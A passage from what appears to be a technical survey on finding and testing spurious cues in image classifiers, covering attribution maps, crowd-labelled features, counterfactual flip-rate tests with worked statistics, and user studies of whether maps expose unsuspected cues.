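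Ten machine learning experts tried the program, and eight strongly agreed that it helps validate models. But they already knew that the Waterbirds classifier was probably biased towards backgrounds, so the study doesn't show that people would find a cue they had no reason to suspect. Retraining with noise over the flagged regions raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.7% to 90.4%, which is better evidence that the clusters were meaningful.

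Users don't have to judge every cluster, because once they mark one as core or spurious, the program applies that label to nearby clusters. Xuan and colleagues warn that this may fail with many classes, because two distant clusters can both be core. Pancake batter and waffle grids would be an example. AttributionScanner also uses the map for the predicted class, so one of the clusters for the pancake errors could well be syrup. Weighting the features by a map of the margin would avoid that.

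### Labelling features with crowd workers

Singla and Feizi started from the network's features and looked for the images that go with them. Like Wong and colleagues, they used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input images. For each class, they took the images that the network assigns to it, multiplied each feature's average value over those images by the feature's weight in the class score, and kept the five features with the largest products. They ignored whether the predictions were correct, because a search limited to errors would miss a cue that always leads to the right answer in the available data and fails only later.

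Workers then saw the class's five most strongly activating images for the feature, with heatmaps and feature attacks, next to a definition of the class and three ordinary examples. They decided whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Either of the last two answers counted as a vote for "spurious".

Singla and Feizi extended each feature's label to the 65 training images of the class that activated the feature most. A second group of workers compared the heatmaps for the top five images with those for the bottom five, and for 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said they showed the same thing. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images with a heatmap for each labelled feature.

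The heatmaps make it possible to test other classifiers. If m is a heatmap scaled from 0 to 1 and z is random noise, the altered image is

x + σ (z ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength. For the class "plate", noise over the region of one spurious feature lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 32.3 percentage points. Noise over the region of another, which Singla and Feizi describe as food, lowered it by 36.9 points, or 24 of the 65 images. Food lies on plates, so some of the noise probably fell on the plate itself. The food feature is also important for "ice cream", and they consider it a source of confusion between the two classes.

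Comparing core and spurious regions is harder, because a larger or brighter heatmap adds more total noise at the same σ. Singla and Feizi repeated some tests with stronger noise on the core regions to make the totals similar. They report similar trends, but this holds for only some of their classes. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points for one spurious and one core feature of each class.

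| Class | Spurious region | Core region, same σ | Core region, similar or larger amount of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| drake | 41.5 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| coucal | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| jacamar | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| house finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

For drakes and ostriches, the classifier seems to rely more on the surroundings than on the core region. For the other three birds, the core region matters more, so the first comparison was misleading.

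### Ranking images by how much of the cue they show

*Spuriosity Rankings* extends the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature and called 630 of them spurious, spread over 357 classes. The features then serve as detectors. An image's spuriosity is the average of its standardised activations on the spurious features S of its class:

s(x) = (1/|S|) Σ_i (r_i(x) − μ_i)/σ_i

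Here r_i(x) is the activation of feature i, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation within the class. Sorting the pancake images this way would put plates covered in berries at one end and plain stacks at the other. The plain stacks are the comparison images, so no one has to edit images or collect new ones.

The study compared the accuracy of 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images of each class. Every model's average accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower when the cues were absent. The models tended to have large gaps for the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The gaps also varied about three times as much between classes as between models, so the data seem to matter more than the type of network. The agreement between models also helps to justify naming features in one network and using them to study others.

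The berry-topped pancakes would show the opposite pattern, because more berries mean more errors. That happened in 15.7% of the classes. A car body is a spurious cue for "car wheel", and the models were on average 54.2 points less accurate on the wheel images that showed the most car body. Like the car body, 63.8% of the spurious features were core features of another class. However, many of the top-ranked images contained several objects or had the wrong label, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

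The images at the two ends can also differ in other ways. For example, plates with the most berries may have the least visible batter, and then the gap reflects both the berries and the batter. But the method takes little training to try on a new dataset. On Waterbirds and on CelebA hair colours, the researchers kept the features of the ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer. This was enough to find the known background cue in Waterbirds and, in CelebA, a link between skin colour and hair colour that they hadn't seen reported before.

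### How components get their names

Both studies name single units of a network. Units are convenient, but one unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, and a pattern may be spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder looks for better components. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions d_i chosen from a long list:

h ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i

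Training keeps the difference between h and the sum of the a_i d_i terms small and penalises nonzero values of a_i, so only a few components are active for any one image. If h is the layer just before the class scores, component i adds a_i (w_waffle − w_pancake) · d_i to the margin, where w_waffle and w_pancake are the weights of the two classes. Any part of h that the sum fails to reproduce has no component to name, even if it affects the prediction.

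Components come without labels, so a person or a language model names each one by looking at the images that activate it most, often with heatmaps, and writing down what they have in common. The name can be too narrow. A component that responds to red might be named "strawberries" because strawberries are the reddest objects in the set, even though tomatoes activate it at half the strength. The same name would be too broad for a component that responds to strawberries on cream but not to strawberries in a bowl.

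The 95% agreement that Singla and Feizi found doesn't rule this out, because their workers compared only the most active images within one class. Feature attacks were supposed to help when a heatmap covered several things, but the workers seldom mentioned them. In their written reasons, they used "highlighted", for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", for the attacks, 29 times. Most of the names therefore still depend on heatmaps, which show where a cue is but not what it is. Singla and Feizi add that the method may miss attributes such as gender, which have no particular place in the image.

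A better test is to choose photographs by the proposed name rather than by the activation. Suppose a component called "berries" is active in 90 of 100 photographs with berries, but also in 60 of 100 photographs with cherry tomatoes. "Small, round and red" would then be a better name, and blueberries would be the next thing to try.

Naming a component correctly doesn't show that it caused any errors. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read gender from the features of their hair-colour models. It worked almost as well on the balanced ResNet-50 as on the biased one, scoring 0.972 and 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A good food classifier can also have a berry component, since it needs one for strawberry shortcake. Testing whether berries caused the pancake errors means checking how much more weight the component has for waffles than for pancakes, and whether the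 prediction changes when the berries are removed.

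## Testing whether the cue causes the wrong prediction

The fourth premise is that changing only the berries changes the prediction. The direct test is to run the classifier on two versions of the same photograph that differ only in the berries. This requires no attribution map or access to the network's weights. Counting how many misclassified photographs contain berries can't establish the premise, because berries often appear with cream, which could be causing the errors instead.

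The main versions of the test are these:

| Test | Starting photographs | Change | Result if berries cause the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | berry-topped pancakes classified as waffles | take the berries away | the prediction becomes pancakes |
| Addition | plain pancakes classified correctly | put berries on them | the prediction becomes waffles |
| Replacement | berry-topped pancakes classified as waffles | swap the berries for a neutral object of the same size | the prediction becomes pancakes |
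| Cue alone | berries with no pancakes or waffles | none | the classifier predicts waffles |

Removing the berries shows whether the existing errors depended on them, and adding berries shows whether they can produce new errors. Sometimes only one of these tests finds an effect. If cream is also enough to make the classifier predict waffles, removing the berries from a plate with both won't change the prediction, but adding berries to a plain plate may still cause an error. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) use removal to decide which cues to train away, while Wong and colleagues used addition, pasting a fence and water into photographs.

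Replacing the berries with a folded napkin keeps the batter beneath them hidden. If the classifier still predicts waffles, hiding the batter may be enough to cause the error.

The cue-alone test, which shows the classifier only the suspected cue, is the hardest to pass. For a classifier of 101 dishes, a bowl of berries is little evidence for waffles over strawberry shortcake, so berries could easily fail this test and still cause the classifier to label a plate of pancakes as waffles.

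### Flip rates and the spurious score

Paired images are two versions of an image that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether the cue is present. The flip rate is the share of these pairs in which the predicted class changes when the cue is added or removed.

Adebayo and colleagues use a one-directional flip rate, which they call the spurious score, to check whether a classifier depends on a cue that they planted in its training data. For a classifier f, a cue c and the class j that goes with the cue in training, it is

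SC_c,j(f) = P[ f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

where f(x) is the predicted class of an image x without the cue, and x + c is the same image with the cue added. In words, it is the share of images that move to class j when the cue appears, among those that the classifier did not already assign to j.

They call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for any of their three planted cues, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for all cues and classes. These thresholds give a clear contrast for an experiment but leave a wide gap. A berry cue that matters only when the batter is hard to see would probably score between the two.

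*S²COPE* (2026) reports a flip rate for skin photographs, in which coloured calibration patches tend to accompany benign lesions. Inserting a patch into photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had labelled correctly caused it to misclassify 74.9% of them. After retraining on filtered data, the flip rate was still 59.9%.

### A test on 100 plates

Suppose someone photographs 100 plates of pancakes twice, once plain and once with berries, and the classifier gives these invented results:

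| | With berries: pancakes | With berries: waffles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: pancakes | 76 | 18 |
| Plain: waffles | 2 | 4 |

Twenty predictions change, so the flip rate is 20%. The spurious score is 18/94, or 19%, because it excludes the six plain plates that the classifier already labels waffles. Adding berries raises the error rate from 6% to 22%, a net increase of 16 percentage points.

If berries had no systematic effect, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The exact version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, computes how often 20 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 2:

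p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + C(20,2)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 211 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0004

Here C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 changes, and the factor of 2 covers uneven splits in the other direction.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the p-value doesn't measure how much the berries matter. Its formula doesn't use the 80 unchanged pairs, so the same 18 and 2 changes among 10,000 plates would give the same p-value, even though berries would then add only 0.16 points to the error rate. A better summary is the 16-point increase with its 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 8 to 24 points.

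The flip rate also depends on which plates are tested. In the earlier two-class example, berries raise every margin by 2.60, but the prediction changes only if the plain plate's margin was between −2.60 and 0. With the same classifier and berries, the flip rate would therefore be much higher for ambiguous photographs than for clear ones. The average change in the margin depends less on which photographs are used.

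Measuring the margin also helps when several cues support the same class. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted cues. Changing a single cue rarely changed the prediction, because the others outweighed it. A test based on changes in the prediction found no cues in three of five training runs, while one based on the margin found all eight.

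The most important control is a placebo, an edit of the same kind that doesn't change the suspected cue. Suppose a napkin of the same size, in the same place, changes seven predictions to waffles and one to pancakes. That is a net increase of 6 points in waffle predictions, which leaves about 10 of the original 16 points attributable to the berries themselves.

A placebo is essential when the test uses photographs chosen because they were misclassified. Many of these photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, where almost any large edit can change the prediction. Alavi first compared suspected cues with minor pixel changes, and the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos. When Alavi used placebos as the comparison instead, the test confirmed none. The reason for this correction is sound, but it should be tested again because Alavi made it after seeing the problem.

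The plates should also be new, not those that first suggested the berries, and independent of each other. A hundred photographs of five plates provide much less evidence than photographs of a hundred plates. If someone tests 20 possible cues, about one will reach p < 0.05 by chance. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by 20, which gives 0.008 here.

### Real photographs that show only the cue

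Neuhaus and colleagues ran the cue-alone test on ImageNet with real photographs. They first searched its 1,000 classes for candidate cues, using the 2,048 features φ(x) of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small misleading changes.

Multiplying each feature by its weight for class k gives a list of 2,048 contributions, ψ_k(x). The researchers applied principal component analysis to these lists, which finds the directions in which the training images of a class differ most. If some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder and others don't, one of these directions may correspond to the feeder. Direction v_l contributes

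α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

to the class score, where ψ̄_k is the average list for the class, ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and 1 is a list of ones. The contributions of all directions, plus a constant, add up to the class score.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, they started from a plain grey image and altered it in 200 small steps to increase α_l. They kept the ten directions whose resulting pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. This favours harmful cues, because a high hummingbird score for a picture of a feeder with no bird suggests that the network may mistake feeders for hummingbirds.

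A researcher then looked at each picture, the five training images with the highest α_l, and their Grad-CAM maps. A direction counted as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five training images showed that same thing, and the maps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained. A spurious cue need not appear in most of a class's training images. For example, a feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird images and partly visible in another 15%.

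To test the cues, the researchers sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α_l. They looked for photographs that the network and three ordinary classifiers all assigned to the class even though the class object was absent. They found between 77 and 179 such photographs for each cue they examined this way. All four models labeled graffiti without a train "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala", and jets of water "fireboat".

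This is strong evidence that the cues can trigger the classes, since the photographs contain no editing artefacts and four classifiers made the same mistake. It doesn't show how often they do, because the search selected photographs that the classifiers got wrong. Measuring that would require a random sample of graffiti photographs. The photographs also have no matching versions without the cue, so something else in them may have contributed to the mistakes.

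The researchers turned 100 of the cues into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 cue-only photographs each. They relaxed the selection rule so that only two of the four classifiers had to make the mistake. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that a random test photograph of the cue's associated class gets a higher score for that class than a random cue-only photograph. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and chance is 0.5.

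| Classifier | Training data | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

The ResNet-50 scored low partly because it was used to choose the photographs, so the comparison between training sets is more informative. ImageNet-21k is a much larger collection with separate classes for things like bird feeders and eucalyptus, which encourages a classifier to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. Training on it reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

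Neuhaus and colleagues also subtracted the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class scores, without retraining. The ResNet-50's AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. For the ViT-B trained only on ImageNet, the AUC rose only from 0.850 to 0.859. The directions therefore account for part of the effect in the ResNet-50, where the researchers found them, but little of it in the ViT-B.

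These classifiers date from 2023 or earlier. More recently, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automated the search in a vision transformer and found spurious concepts for two of the same classes, hummingbird and freight car. It counts a concept as spurious if the model relies on it but unbiased data rarely shows it with the class, so the result depends on which photographs serve as the unbiased reference. If 60% of the reference photographs of waffles had berries, this rule would probably not count berries as spurious.

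### Why removing a cue can mislead

A grey patch over the berries can change the prediction by itself, as it can in occlusion maps. Jain, Salman and colleagues studied this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) by blacking out small squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and giving the results to a ResNet-50. When they hid half of each photograph, the predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least important regions first.

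A photograph with scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword, and a model can misclassify it as one. In a removal test, someone could wrongly conclude from this change in prediction that the hidden region caused the original prediction. Other fill colours had similar effects. Blurring caused less bias but left some of the hidden content recognisable.

Inpainting, which fills the hole with generated content, looks more natural but has a different problem. On a plate of pancakes, the program will probably replace the berries with more pancake. Either removing the berries or adding pancake could then correct the prediction, so the result doesn't show that the berries were responsible. Replacing the berries with a napkin avoids this because it doesn't add any visible pancake.

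An inpainting program may also change images in ways that other programs wouldn't. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) checked for this by regenerating all its edited images with a second program of a different type. The models it studied still relied mainly on the size, position and visual prominence of objects. This check is useful for catching one program's quirks, but it wouldn't solve the pancake problem if both programs painted batter under the berries.

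### Removing tokens from a transformer

A convolutional network requires a complete grid of pixels, so other pixels must replace the berries. A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token, so one can delete the berries' tokens without replacing them.

Jain and colleagues compared removing patches of a photograph from a vision transformer's input with blacking out squares in the photographs given to a ResNet-50. The transformer usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the photograph were missing. When its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. The ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph once a quarter of it was hidden.

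The bias also affects attribution maps that depend on hiding regions. LIME's maps for the ResNet-50 changed so much with the fill colour that they agreed with each other little better than random maps. Hiding the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as hiding random regions. LIME's map for the transformer, made by deleting tokens, was clearly better than a random one. A removal test on an ordinary convolutional network may therefore fail to distinguish a good map from a useless one.

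Training the ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the squares blacked out largely solved the problem. However, the retrained network is a different classifier, and it may confuse pancakes with waffles for different reasons.

Token removal isn't perfectly precise. Removing a patch that contains part of a berry can also remove cream or batter. Nor does removal fill in the batter hidden under the berries, so the test shows what the classifier predicts when the berries are removed from the image, not what it would predict for the same dish served without berries.

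Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use token removal to look for influential regions outside the labelled object. They delete the 196 tokens of a photograph one at a time and record how much the probability of the true class falls. They then divide the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential token is outside the box. They tested three transformers of the same design, trained with labels or with one of two methods that need no labels, DINO and MAE. These are the average ratios on ImageNet:

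| Training method | Photographs all three models got right | Photographs at least one model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that misclassified photographs tend to involve more spurious cues. Their results support this mainly for small objects. When the box covered more than 80 tokens, the ratios for the label-trained and MAE models were higher on the photographs that all models got right. The pattern also reversed for these two models when the researchers compared the average fall outside the box with the average fall inside it.

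A more basic problem with using these ratios to explain errors is that they measure support for the true class, not the change in the margin. Deleting one token at a time can also miss repeated cues, as hiding one berry at a time did in the five-berry example.

Kang and colleagues also compared their ranking of tokens with Grad-CAM's. In the label-trained model, masking the top 20 tokens in their ranking lowered the probability of the true class by 0.20, while masking Grad-CAM's top 20 lowered it by 0.11. This test favours their method because the method ranks tokens by the effect of removing them.

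### Test photographs made by image generators

Photographing every plate twice is slow, and for many cues impossible, but image generators can produce the second version. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that does this. One model writes a caption for a test photograph, and a language model changes one detail of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or a secondary object. An image generator then edits the photograph to match the new caption. Automatic filters discard captions that alter the labelled object and images that don't fit the intended edit.

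They applied it to 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers often rely on context. As a control, they had the generator reproduce each photograph without editing it.

| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Reproduced without an edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

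The control shows that passing a photograph through the generator alone does little harm. When one edit replaced the huskies pulling a sled with schnauzers, the ResNet-50 no longer classified the image as a dog sled. The dogs' breed isn't part of what "dog sled" means, so breed is a plausible spurious cue, and ordinary test photographs would hardly reveal it.

The overall drops are harder to interpret. Fifteen people examined a sample of 50 edited images and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. In one of the failures, an edit turned a typewriter labelled "space bar" into a stapler, which has no space bar. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much, but if 5% of the edited images really had lost the labelled object, they could account for up to 5 points of a drop that is only 4 to 8 points in total.

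An edit can also change too little, so a low flip rate can mean that the edits failed. Alavi used a newer pipeline in which one model proposes cues, an inpainting program makes the edits and a vision-language model checks them. The edits almost never damaged the object, but only 14–43% of those that passed the check had changed the background as intended. If adding berries changes 20% of predictions but only 30% of the edits add berries, the measured flip rate will be about 6%.

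### Checking that only the cue changed

The simplest automatic check is to see where the two versions differ. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds up the size of the change at each pixel, counting changes inside the region that should determine the class as positive and changes elsewhere as negative. A positive total means that most of the change occurred inside that region. For the pancakes, the region would cover the berries, and the total should be strongly positive.

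A location check won't detect a second change in the same place, such as berries that come with extra cream. Classifiers for other attributes can help here. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, alter an image x until the score of one classifier, f_b, falls, and then measure how much the score of another, f₁, changes on the altered image x′:

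relative change = [f₁(x′) − f₁(x)] / [f_b(x′) − f_b(x)]

The ratio tests whether two classifiers rely on the same features. Deliberately mixing an eyebrow classifier into a smile classifier raised the ratio for eyebrows in one photograph from 0.01 to 0.97. To check a berry edit, f_b could be a berry detector and f₁ a cream detector, and the ratio should be close to zero. A cream detector that relies on berries would give a false alarm.

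The study also shows that counting how often a cue and a label occur together isn't enough to tell whether a classifier uses the cue. In the training labels, being male correlated strongly with having a big nose, but altering a face to change one classifier's answer had little effect on the other's, so the classifiers had not used the correlation.

The edit can also be restricted while the generator is making it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds a penalty for changes to factors that should stay the same. Without some restriction, a program that only tries to change the prediction may add noise that people can barely see. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that such noise gives no information about the concepts a model relies on, and recommends changing a single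 concept per image.

People should still inspect a random sample of the edits. If they check 50 and find no bad ones, the true share of bad edits could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 berry edits also damaged the batter, and that 18 predictions changed. In the worst case, all 10 bad edits are among the 18, which leaves 8 changes in 90 good pairs, or 9%. In the best case, none are, and the rate is 18 of 90, or 20%. Inspecting the 18 changed pairs would give the actual rate and take only a few minutes.

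### Switching off a component

With access to the network, one can also leave the photograph alone and change a component inside it. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied how practitioners do this. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, and split its image representation into components with a sparse autoencoder. Their workflow has four steps:

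1. **Predict.** Run the model on one photograph and note the wrong answer.
2. **Review.** Rank the components by attribution and look at images that activate them. The attribution of component j is R_j = a_j ∂y/∂a_j, its activation times the gradient of the model's output y.
3. **Hypothesise.** Propose a component that might be responsible, such as one that responds to berries.
4. **Test.** Change its activation from a_j to a_j(1 + m) and run the model again. Setting m to −1 switches the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles it.

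Eight machine learning researchers and engineers each worked on two debugging tasks during an interview of about 40 minutes. In both tasks, an easily visible cue had led the model to a wrong answer. Participants started with only the attributions and example images, and were later also given the controls for changing components.

| What participants did or said | Participants (of 8) |
|---|---|
| tested a possible cause by changing a component | 8 |
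| stated a hypothesis before making the change | 6 |
| switched off suspected components | 7 |
| strengthened components for the right answer | 2 |
| based their trust on how the model responded | 6 |
| acknowledged limits to their causal conclusions | 5 |
| worried about side effects on other components | 3 |
| said that correcting single images was not enough | 3 |

All eight participants corrected the prediction in both tasks, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. Labarta and colleagues warn that this is little evidence of how people would do on harder problems, since the cues were easy to see and nobody failed. Participants also always got the controls after the attribution-only phase, so their growing familiarity with the task may explain part of the change in how they reasoned.

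One participant corrected the prediction in the first task on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or identifying the component that caused it. A corrected prediction is therefore weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, especially after several attempts. In the pancake photograph, strengthening a batter component could correct the prediction whether or not the berries had caused the error.

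A failed correction is also ambiguous, because a network may represent the same cue in several places. If the prediction stays at waffles after someone switches off a "berries" component, the berries may still be affecting it through other components. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compared removing a single direction from a model's representation with training a classifier on edited images. On pictures of faces, removing the direction scored 22.6 on the study's measure of improvement, while training on edited images scored 70.6. The study attributes the difference to redundant directions that still carried the cue.

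A change that corrects one photograph may also cause errors on others, such as those of strawberry shortcake. One participant suggested showing a score for the effect on the whole model next to every local correction. For the food classifier, that would mean applying the change to a full test set, including berry-topped waffles and shortcake, and counting both new and corrected errors.

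## Whether maps reveal a cue nobody suspected

Discovering an unknown cue is harder than confirming a suspected one, but maps are most useful for discovery because a suspected cue can be tested without them. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make this point about medical X-rays, where nobody can list in advance every stamp or marking that a classifier might use.

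Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a cue, so they know the right answer, and then check whether the maps highlight it or whether people find it.

### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known success is an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

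Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

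| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations, without being told about it. That is a large effect for a small study. But snow is easy to see, and a careful viewer could have worked out the rule without a map, since the rule fits all ten predictions. The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some of the improvement may come from the second look, or from being asked again whether the classifier could be trusted, which hints that something is wrong with it.

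### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

People can fail to draw the right conclusion from a map that highlights a cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) separately tested the maps and the people reading them. They placed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network on the resulting images. The network correctly classified 97% of the backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background as a cue.

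They compared 15 kinds of map with two ideal maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The strict ideal puts all the brightness on the background. The relaxed ideal also leaves out the animal, but weights the background by the map the same method produces for that background with no animal in it. Similarity to the relaxed ideal ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they concluded that the maps do identify the background.

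The relaxed standard is lenient because each method helps define its own target. One method scored 0.98 on it but only 0.075 on the strict standard, where most of the others scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The strict standard may also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures can be highly accurate both on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone. If a classifier uses both, a correct map should highlight both.

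In the second part of the study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Type of map | Normal model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 2 |
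| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. They were much firmer about a model trained on partly wrong labels, which got median ratings of 1 or 2, and they judged that model overwhelmingly by its predictions. Judging by predictions does little to expose a spurious cue, because a model that relies on backgrounds is usually right when the usual background is present. Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people can recognise dogs, so participants might pay more attention to the maps on a task where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

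### When nobody mentions the cue

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied cues that the user doesn't know about. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. The tasks were classifying hand X-rays by the patient's stage of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images in the class "pre-puberty". They kept faulty models that almost always switched their prediction to the cue's class when the cue appeared, and normal models that almost never did.

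They again used SSIM, this time for three measures:

- **Known-cue detection** compares the faulty model's map of an image that contains the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty model's map with a normal model's map on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert anyone to the fault.
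- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps on images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look as guilty as the faulty one. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the faulty model.

The ranges below cover input gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The study's rule of thumb is that a similarity of 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

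| Measure | Tag, hand X-rays | Tag, dogs | Blur, hand X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.24–0.29 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Normal model against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.73–0.77 | – |

The maps highlighted the tag but mostly not the blur, even though the faulty models depended on both. A blurred background is also hard to spot on a map because there is no separate object to highlight.

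The false alarms are the most worrying result. On the dog photographs, the normal models' maps matched the "only the tag matters" ideal about as well as the faulty models' maps did. For input gradients, the normal models' maps came closer, at 0.76 against 0.71. A bright tag on such a map is therefore almost no evidence that the model relies on the tag. On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation, which had failed the random-weights check, had the highest known-cue score (0.81) but also the highest false-alarm score (0.68).

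The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them as evidence that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue, but by their own rule of thumb most of the values are low, which means the two models' maps looked different. Maps from two normal models trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, so interpreting the values requires that comparison. In practice, an engineer has only one model and no normal one to compare it with, so a map that differs from a normal model's may not look wrong.

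Their user study tests discovery more directly. Two hundred people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. Half had trained a model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious cues. One group saw only predictions. The other groups also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as the tag, that the user defines with example images. The table shows the median ratings.

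| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Among people who hadn't been told about spurious cues, those who saw maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The maps raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The median rating with maps was the same among people who had been told about the cues. The only group that rejected the model had been told about the cues and also had TCAV scores, and TCAV can test for the tag only if someone thinks of it first.

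### Cues that are certain to matter

The dispute over the bamboo forest arose because a classifier could use either the animal or the background. Zhou and colleagues removed that ambiguity by making the planted cue the only thing that could predict the label. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species and gave each photograph one of two new labels by coin toss. Then they altered every image that had been given one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. Because the bird no longer predicted the label, a classifier that ignored the watermark would be right about half the time.

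They trained 100 such models, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy of them scored above 95% on test images and must therefore have relied on the alteration. For these models, the researchers measured how much of each map's total attribution fell in the altered region F:

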